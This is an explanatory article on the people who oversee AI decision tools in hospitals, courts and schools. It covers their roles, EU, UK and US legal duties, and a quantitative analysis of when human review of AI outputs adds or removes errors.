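# People who mediate between AI systems and the institutions that use them: oversight roles in healthcare, education and criminal justice

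## What these roles are and who holds them

Hospitals, insurers, courts, police forces, schools and universities use AI systems to inform decisions about individual people, such as a diagnosis, a prison sentence or a finding that a student cheated. Many of these institutions place a staff member, or mediator, between the system's output and the decision. Mediators may check individual outputs, explain outputs to colleagues, or monitor the system for faults over months.

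A hospital tool for reading CT scans of the head, used as a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the differences between these roles. The tool detects fresh bleeding inside the skull, marks suspect regions on the image, attaches a probability score and moves worrying scans up the queue. The people who oversee it include a radiologist and a clinical safety officer, who is responsible for the safety of the hospital's clinical software.

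Suppose the tool marks an old, harmless calcium deposit as a bleed. The radiologist who consults the marks while reading the scan is a *user* of the tool. If the radiologist judges the mark to be wrong and leaves it out of the report, they are also acting as a *case reviewer*, a person who checks an AI output about one case and accepts, changes or rejects it. Rejecting the mark is an override. If the bleed were real, it would be a wrongful override, which replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

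The emergency doctor who ordered the scan has to act on it, perhaps without seeing the image. When the radiologist phones to explain why the high score does not mean a bleed, they become a *translator*, someone who interprets AI output for colleagues who must act on it. Organisation researchers also use the term "algorithmic broker". Elsewhere the translator may be a separate person, as with the Dutch police intelligence officers who interpret crime predictions and the nurses at Duke University's hospital who relay sepsis warnings.

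If false alarms pile up after a software update, or among patients from one scanner, a radiologist reading one scan at a time may put each down to bad luck. The safety officer reviews the pattern across many cases and weighs the harm from needless or missed treatment. This role is the *system monitor*, who watches performance over time and can have others change or stop the system. In the worked example, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor.

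One person may hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses the tool, overrides it and reports odd patterns to the people monitoring the whole system. Combining roles requires fewer people, but the person checking the output has often already seen it while forming a view, so the check is less independent than an ordinary second opinion.

### Human oversight and its three layers

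Gaube and colleagues, who work in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

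Oversight must be "deliberate" under that definition, so an institution has to assign people to the task, train them and give them a place in the organisation. A nurse who happens to notice a fault does not qualify as an oversight arrangement. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. The effectiveness test is the most demanding part, since a hospital could employ reviewers who read every output and override some of them daily and still fail it. The definition leaves open who decides what counts as "sufficient".

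Oversight can succeed at three levels. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or meets a case it can't handle. The next is error detection, in which the overseer identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, in which the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Oversight limits the errors that people introduce only at this highest level.

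Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers.

In *real-time oversight*, the overseer follows the work as it happens and can halt, change or override individual outputs before they do harm. The radiologist correcting a report is an example.

*Systemic oversight* covers many outputs together, over days, weeks or longer. In the scan example, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports. They look for problems such as drift, a change in performance over time because the data or the setting has changed. They may recalibrate or retrain the model, or change staff training or the order in which people read scans.

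*Compliance oversight* means holding the system to regulations and contracts. A hospital compliance officer might respond to patients' reports by ordering the vendor to retrain the model, and a regulator can withdraw approval.

People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass a problem to another layer. A second example, from hiring, shows why they need to. An AI system scores recorded job interviews, and its transcription is worse when the sound is poor, and worse again when the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager can spot one bad recording and disregard the score. But a technician has to compare scores across groups to find that a whole class of applicants is losing marks, and a compliance officer has to judge whether that is unfair treatment.

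Case reviewers work in the real-time layer, and system monitors work in the systemic and compliance layers. The scheme treats translators' work as communication between people and between layers, and gives them no layer of their own. In the air traffic control example, safety engineers also translate in the opposite direction, turning controllers' complaints into technical specifications for developers. The scheme's proposers acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible where several AI agents act on one another, and that more would then depend on restrictions built in before deployment.

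### In the loop and on the loop

Two older phrases describe a person's role in a decision. A *human in the loop* approves the system's output before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* monitors the system while it runs by itself and can step in. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, set out both terms at a 2025 seminar, whose proceedings are Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

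The scan tool combines both. It reorders the queue without anyone's approval, and the radiologist can put a scan back in its place, which is supervision on the loop. No report goes out until a radiologist signs it, so a person is also in the loop. Using only one of these labels for the whole tool would hide the risk that a scan with a missed bleed could wait at the bottom of the queue before anyone looked at it.

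Definitions of a human "in the loop" vary widely. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, even some people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They do not require the person to be competent or have real influence, because they want to study laws that put people in the loop without checking for either. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term more loosely still, to any system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. Other legal scholars are stricter and exclude a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions. An institution that reports having a human in the loop therefore reveals little about what that person does.

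Whether a person is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, lifts have been fully automatic since they stopped having operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, a person is still in charge.

### Who does the work

The table matches the functions to posts in the three sectors. The hospital entries largely follow the scan example from Gaube and colleagues. The other entries match the same functions to posts that insurers, courts, police forces and schools commonly already have. Job titles vary by country.

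| Function | Hospitals and health insurers | Courts, probation and police | Schools and universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Reporting radiologist; insurer's medical reviewer | Judge; probation officer; examiner who checks a facial recognition match | Teacher or examiner; member of a misconduct panel |
| Translator | Radiologist explaining a result to the treating doctor; nurse relaying an alert | Police intelligence officer; probation officer explaining a risk score to the court | Academic integrity officer; student adviser |
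| System monitor, for performance | Senior radiologist; clinical safety officer | Data or analysis team | Learning technology or data team |
| System monitor, for legal duties | Compliance officer | Legal or data protection officer | Data protection officer |

The table omits the patient, pupil or defendant whom the decision concerns, though that person can sometimes also be an overseer. In an example on automatic insulin pumps, Gaube and colleagues treat the person with diabetes as the main real-time overseer, with parents or a school nurse sometimes taking over. Langer and colleagues, by contrast, do not regard patients who use a mental health chatbot as oversight personnel. Mediators, as defined here, act for an institution, so a person with diabetes who adjusts a pump at home is not one.

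### Why institutions insert a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision, and reducing harm is only one of them. They don't claim the list is complete, and the reasons differ sharply in what they require of the person.

The most familiar role is *correction*. A reviewer may catch a plain error, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or counteract bias. For example, a risk estimate for an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will discount it. To illustrate plain error, Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a Michigan unemployment insurance system that flagged claimants for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to answer. A later audit found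 that 93 per cent of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. These figures come from an audit, not a trial, so human review may not explain the whole difference, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate. *Resilience*, a closely related role, means having someone who can take over or shut the system down when it breaks.

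A person may also be there to *give reasons*. A prisoner refused parole needs to know why to accept or contest the refusal, and some models produce no usable reason. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI is involved in it. But in the same study, the origin of the data affected people's judgement far more than whether a human or a machine decided.

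The argument from *dignity* has a strong and a weaker version. In the strong version, letting a machine settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, and having a human decide is a mark of respect whatever the outcome. In the weaker version, a human decision-maker matters because they make other things possible, such as a hearing or an answer to an objection. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it does not support using a reviewer who never hears from the affected person.

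The *accountability* motive is to have someone answer for the result. This is fair when the person has the information, time and power to decide. But an institution can also use a powerless employee to absorb the blame, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. The *interface* motive is to have someone enter data or put results into words for the people who need them.

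The remaining three motives have little to do with the quality of the individual decision. A *stand-in* is evidence that the institution has done something about the risks of automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for this purpose. *Friction* uses human slowness to keep a process from running too fast. The *"warm body"* is there to preserve a job. Professions seldom state that last motive so bluntly, and in public they tend to argue about catching errors instead.

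A person whose role is to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone whose role is to give reasons must understand how the system reached its output but doesn't need the power to alter it, and a "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs neither. The reasons for including a person can also conflict, as when a court keeps a judge for the sake of dignity even though a model would predict reoffending more accurately. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask lawmakers to specify which role they intend. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the arrangement has worked, since a study showing that reviewers do not improve accuracy is conclusive only if accuracy was their purpose.

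### From plant operator to "algorithmist"

Engineers met the same difficulty long before hospitals did. Bainbridge, a British psychologist, studied industrial process control, where designers hoped to remove the unreliable human operator. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation could expand the problems with the operator instead of ending them. Designers who automate everything they can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could work out how to automate, and give little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator must monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

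Ironically, the remaining work needs more skill. Bainbridge's first point, as put in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution. An unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless when they had to take over. Gaube and colleagues see the same problem in AI oversight, because people who rely on a system get less practice in the judgement they need to oversee it. The radiologist's override and the report to the systemic layer are almost the same as Bainbridge's two tasks.

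Thirty years later, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier proposed a new profession to do this work. Their "algorithmists" would be experts in computer science, mathematics and statistics who review big-data predictions and, like accountants, vow impartiality and confidentiality. In a passage quoted by the assurance blog UWCISA (2014), algorithmists examine the choice of data, the analytical tools and the interpretation of results, and in a dispute they get access to the algorithm and dataset behind a decision. The pair's 2013 Quartz article, *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, also describes external algorithmists who would audit predictions when a court or regulator required it, take on companies as clients and regulate themselves through a code of conduct.

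The people in the scan example work for the hospital, and most of them know medicine better than statistics. Gaube and colleagues work through four cases (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology). In these cases, oversight falls to hiring managers, controllers, patients, doctors, engineers and compliance staff, not to a newly created profession. The clearest new institution is a committee for AI oversight. The cases are researchers' illustrations, not a survey of employers, so they are weak evidence on how many specialist posts exist. They do suggest that mediation is, for now, mostly a duty added to existing jobs.

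The EU's AI Act requires overseers for high-risk systems. According to Lauber-Rönsberg's talk in Langer and colleagues, these may be employees who already use the system in their work or third parties. The Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, so an institution could train a radiologist or hire a specialist. Gaube and colleagues likewise count both experts in the task and people trained specifically to monitor AI systems as possible overseers, and they mention a control centre where oversight staff could work as a team. Adding oversight to existing jobs has a risk, which they found when they wrote down who was responsible for what in the hiring example. There were two formally designated overseers, and it might not have been clear which of them was responsible.

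## What the law requires of the person overseeing an AI system

The general laws on AI and automated decisions place duties on organisations, not on the radiologist, teacher or probation officer who reviews the system's output. These organisations may be the company that supplies the system or the hospital, university or police force that uses it. The EU's AI Act and the US federal rules require them to put a suitable person in charge of oversight. European and British data protection law instead attaches consequences to decisions in which no person took a real part.

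| Rule | Who owes the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Suppliers and users of any AI system | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (design for oversight) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 (assigning overseers) | Organisations using high-risk systems | The same two dates |
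| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations deciding how personal data is used | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, in the UK | 5 February 2026 |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D | Police and other law enforcement bodies | 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | April 2026 for its minimum practices |
| California's automated-decision rules | Businesses | 1 January 2027 |

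### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Both articles cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, the body that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the body that uses it.

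Article 14 is mainly about the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
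- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A case reviewer most needs the middle three items on the list, and a system monitor needs the first and last. No item is specific to the translator, who has to help someone else understand the output.

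Crootof and colleagues wanted lawmakers to specify what the person in the loop is for, and Article 14 does so. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the provider only has to make the five abilities possible, and it can build a good override control that no reviewer uses. The item on automation bias is weaker still, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have it.

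The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. It must describe both kinds in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions. So if the instructions require a reviewer to open the original scan before accepting a result, skipping that step could put the hospital in breach.

Article 26(2) sets out the institution's central duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article defines none of these four terms and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

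The rest of Article 26 adds duties that suit a system monitor. Deployers must monitor the system's operation and, if it may present a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, and to describe their oversight measures in that assessment.

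Article 14 prescribes how people should check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate. That exception covers many of the bodies most likely to use the technology. Article 26(10) still bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search run after the event.

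### The revised literacy duty and the later dates

Article 4 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who operate or use AI on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Under the amended article, providers and deployers need only take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take account of their staff's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the system.

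A school could now meet Article 4 by running a sensible training course, even if some teachers learned little from it. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) will still require the person assigned to oversee them to have the necessary competence.

The new wording and dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July 2026 and which entered into force three days later. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the legislators postponed the high-risk rules so that technical standards and other support could be ready first. The rules now apply to the listed uses, such as a university's exam-marking system, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For regulated products, such as a scan-reading tool that counts as a high-risk medical device, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

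If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. A private hospital could in principle run an old, unaltered tool for years without an Article 26 overseer. Mayer Brown considered the position of public authorities unclear after the amendments, but Article 111(2) in Osborne Clarke's version sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities.

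The Act exempts some systems that perform only a "preparatory task" from the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 interpret this exemption narrowly. According to Mayer Brown's summary, a system that directs an official to relevant data may be preparatory, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and remains high-risk. On that reading, the oversight duties still apply to a scoring system when a person reviews its scores and makes the final decision.

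### Data protection law in the EU

The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply, but Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

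Organisations may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Further limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

An institution cannot avoid these rules merely by having an employee approve each result. Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit bureau. As Rijo explains it, a company that produces a score can itself be making the automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

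The penalties can be large. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. The European Data Protection Board's summary notes that Uber has since changed its practices and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling.

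The authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so the ruling is an imperfect precedent for situations where a person reviews each decision too briefly. But according to a lawyer's account, *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* (Mondaq), the authority also held that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

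The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Britain had inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

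Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it lacked "meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. Where automated decisions remain lawful, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

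For most decisions, then, UK law lets an organisation either involve a person properly, in which case these articles no longer apply, or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. An organisation does neither when it assumes that a nominal reviewer is enough and provides no safeguards.

The statute does not explain "meaningful", so the ICO's interpretation matters a good deal. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what the human reviewer should do and be:

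- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not regard these criteria as exhaustive. The reviewer should meet them in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases get no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. It should also consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, because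 reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

The draft gives a simple example of adequate involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data, which is easy to understand, and decides to issue a warning. Meeting the same criteria would be much harder for someone reviewing a risk score built from dozens of variables.

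The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. In July, it still listed the guidance as being drafted, with publication due in "Winter 2026". As of November, a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions was still to come. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026.

The Data Protection Act 2018 sets parallel rules for police forces and other law enforcement bodies. Section 50A defines a solely automated decision in the same way and also makes the extent of profiling a factor, but it covers only decisions with an *adverse* legal or similarly significant effect. Section 50B forbids solely automated decisions based on sensitive data unless the person has given explicit consent or the law requires or authorises the decision.

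Section 50C imposes the same kinds of safeguard as Article 22C, but a police force may withhold them where this is necessary to avoid, for example, prejudicing an investigation or endangering public security. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The affected person may not know about the decision or have a chance to object, so the officer who reconsiders it may be the only check, and this check comes after the decision has taken effect. The ICO's draft does not cover law enforcement and directs police to separate guidance, so its five criteria are at most a guide to how the ICO would read the same words in section 50A.

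### Federal and state rules in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, offer a way to appeal, and ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use.

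A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the memorandum's requirements by adding a reviewer. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices but must give written reasons. The memorandum applies to federal veterans' hospitals but not to private hospitals, state courts or local schools.

State laws on government use of AI have often started with inventories and impact assessments. Connecticut's 2023 statute requires the state to list its agencies' AI systems, record whether each one makes or supports decisions, and assess them for unlawful discrimination. A California law of the same year ordered an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, including those that only assist human discretion. Such laws do not set a standard for the person who checks a system's output. Other state laws cover insurance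 denials and risk scores in criminal cases.

California's privacy regulator has gone further for businesses. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which Rijo reports will apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to the ICO's, but they do not apply to government agencies.

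### An official who approves every score in seconds

An admissions officer at a public university might use a system that scores each applicant and recommends rejection below a certain mark. She sees the score and clicks "approve" within a few seconds, without opening the application. She has the authority to override any recommendation but has never done so.

The AI Act lists admissions as a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft guidelines would probably treat the score as more than preparatory. Until December 2027, the university has only the AI literacy duty. After that, the provider may well meet its obligations if the officer can understand the output, reject it and stop the system. The university's compliance is harder to judge. It has assigned an officer with authority, and she may have had proper training, but Article 26(2) contains no express rule on how long she must look at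 a case or what she must read.

A regulator could still argue that the arrangement fails. Article 14 refers to *effective* oversight, and an officer with several hundred files to clear in an afternoon arguably lacks "the necessary support". The regulator's case might be stronger if the instructions for use require her to read the application. But the provider writes those instructions, so the quality of review could depend on how much detail the provider chose to include.

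The GDPR is clearer, and it already applies. Her approval looks like a token review, so the rejections would count as solely automated. The university would then need to show that an exception applied. If an outside company produced the scores, *SCHUFA* suggests that the company might also be making automated decisions.

In the UK, the ICO describes almost the same behaviour in its report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager uses software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has "rubber-stamped" those rejections and that they are solely automated decisions. Decisions about the green candidates in the same process may still have had meaningful human involvement.

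The ICO found the same pattern among real employers. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, yet the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The finding is about recruitment, so it does not show how often university or hospital reviewers do the same. In the admissions officer's case, the university would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards to the applicants she rejected. It could then lawfully keep the process as it was, unless the scores drew on sensitive data such as a disability. If a police officer approved adverse risk scores in the same way, the definition in section 50A would point to the same result.

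In the United States, the answer depends on her employer. M-25-21 does not cover a state university. If a federal official worked this way, the agency could be criticised for oversight that did not suit a high-impact use, but the memorandum sets no minimum for an individual review. California's business rules would fit the facts better, since a reviewer who looks only at the score has not analysed the other relevant information.

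Speed alone does not determine whether a review meets any of these rules. An experienced official might need only seconds to confirm that an applicant lacks a compulsory qualification, and could still meet the ICO's criteria. But that official is hard to tell from one who never looks, because both leave a record of quick approvals. The ICO wants organisations to record how the person was involved, but its draft does not set a minimum reading time or a rate of disagreement that would raise suspicion, or require evidence that reviewers catch errors. The EU's technical standards or British regulations under Article 22D could set such measures. For now institutions have to choose their own, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

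## How a reviewer decides whether to accept or override an output

A radiologist opens a head scan on which the AI tool has marked a bright spot and given an 85 per cent probability that it is a fresh bleed. She has the image, the mark, the score and the patient's notes. She can catch a mistake only if something in that material looks different when the tool is wrong from when it is right.

Gaube and colleagues treat a review like this as a search for cues, and the search can fail in several ways. A cue may be unavailable, for example because an older scan showing the same spot is in another hospital's archive. It may be available but go unnoticed because the screen layout makes it hard to see or the radiologist is in a hurry. Or she may notice the old spot but mistake it for a different one. An institution needs to know which failure it has, because improving the screen layout won't make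 a missing scan available.

A reviewer has reason to question an output when it breaks a known rule of the field, when it conflicts with an independent measurement, or when the case appears to differ from those used to train the system. The tool's own score also helps, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85 of every 100 spots scored at 85 per cent turn out to be bleeds.

The radiologist then weighs conflicting cues. The score is high, but the spot is as dense as calcium and the patient has no symptoms. Her judgement depends on her experience, what she already believes about the tool and how serious she thinks each kind of mistake would be. She can accept the mark, override it, or put off the decision by asking a colleague or ordering another scan.

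People rarely suspend judgement once an AI system has given an answer. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants suspended judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. When money was at stake, participants with AI advice still suspended judgement only 7 per cent of the time, but they overrode the advice more often and answered more accurately.

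### Ability to spot errors and readiness to override

A reviewer who overrides many outputs may be good at spotting errors or merely quick to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, to separate the two. The method distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a person detects errors, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. The paper also applies it to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

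Both can be calculated from two proportions. Let h be the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

c = −½ [Z(h) + Z(f)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for a reviewer who overrides at random, however often, because h and f are then equal. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of error the reviewer wants before overriding. A reviewer with h = 60% and f = 4% has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.75.

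Training that urges reviewers to be more critical may only lower their threshold for rejecting an output (c). They would then catch more errors but also reject more good outputs. Improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones (d′) requires better cues or more skill in reading them.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system gives yes/no answers and gets a share e of its cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share h of those errors, which leaves e(1 − h). The system gets the other 1 − e of cases right, but the reviewer wrongly overrides a share f of them, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

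e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is smaller than e, the error rate without review. Multiplying out and cancelling e gives (1 − e)f < eh, or

f/h < e/(1 − e)

The left side compares how likely the reviewer is to make a good output worse with how likely they are to fix a bad one. The right side is the number of bad outputs per good output.

In 10,000 cases with e = 5%, h = 60% and f = 4%, the system makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 300 of them and leaves 200, but also overrides 4% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which creates 380 new errors. The total rises from 500 to 580, even though the reviewer catches most of the system's errors, because correct outputs outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to 1.

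The condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. With e = 1 per cent, the system makes 100 errors. The same reviewer leaves 40 of them uncorrected and adds 396 new ones, for a total of 436. The reviewer would break even only if f fell from 4 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. With h and f unchanged, this reviewer improves only on systems that are wrong more than 6.25 per cent of the time.

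The reviewer could do better by overriding less. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. The standard model assumes that the evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. Under this model, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 makes the fewest mistakes at e = 5% by correcting only 32 per cent of the errors and overriding 0.7 per cent of the correct outputs. This leaves about 404 errors instead of 580. At e = 1%, the same reviewer can at best reduce 100 errors to about 95 by overriding roughly 15 outputs in 10,000, a record that would look much like that of someone who approves everything.

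*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) considers cases where the AI is more accurate than the unaided person and the final decision always follows any answer on which both agree. It proves that the two together are more accurate than either alone only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right when the person's answer prevails over the AI's.

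They compared their conditions with data from seven clinical studies. The table shows two of these studies alongside the worked example, with rates calculated from the published counts. In one, radiologists used a simulated AI system to classify knee injuries on MRI scans. In the other, endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose growths in the bowel.

| | Decisions | e | h | f | Errors by AI alone | Errors after review |
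|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 4% | 500 | 580 |
| Same reviewer, better system | 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 4% | 100 | 436 |
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 20% | 66% | 20% | 306 | 352 |
| Bowel endoscopy | 10,580 | 27% | 42% | 5.5% | 2,865 | 2,090 |

The radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they made the results worse because they also rejected one in five correct outputs. An institution that measured only the share of errors its reviewers caught would have wrongly ranked the radiologists higher.

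### Unequal harms and the cost of review

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let M be the harm from an AI error that stays in place and W the harm from a wrongful override. Review then reduces total harm if

f/h < (e/(1 − e)) × (M/W)

In the example with e = 5%, review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does at least 1.27 times as much harm as a wrongful override. With e = 1%, the error must do at least 6.6 times as much harm.

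The harm depends on the type of mistake that remains after review, whether the tool or the reviewer made it. Suppose a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If all 500 of the tool's errors are missed bleeds and all 380 wrongful overrides are false alarms, review reduces the harm from 5,000 units to 2,380. If the tool's errors are all false alarms and the reviewer's are all missed bleeds, review raises the harm from 500 units to 4,000. Both cases have the same number of overrides, so an institution has to record the direction of each override as well as the total.

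Review also takes staff time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a rule for single outputs. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from an error, k the cost of a review and r the probability that the result is still wrong afterwards. Review has the lower expected loss only when

q < 1 − r − k/L

If reviewers leave 2 per cent of results wrong and a review costs one hundredth of the loss from an error, outputs less than 97 per cent likely to be correct deserve review. A larger loss justifies more review, but only up to a point. In the worked example, reviewers leave 5.8 per cent of results wrong, so no loss would be large enough to justify reviewing an output that is 95 per cent likely to be right. The rule assumes that every error causes the same loss, and its three quantities are hard to estimate.

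### Automation bias and the order of display

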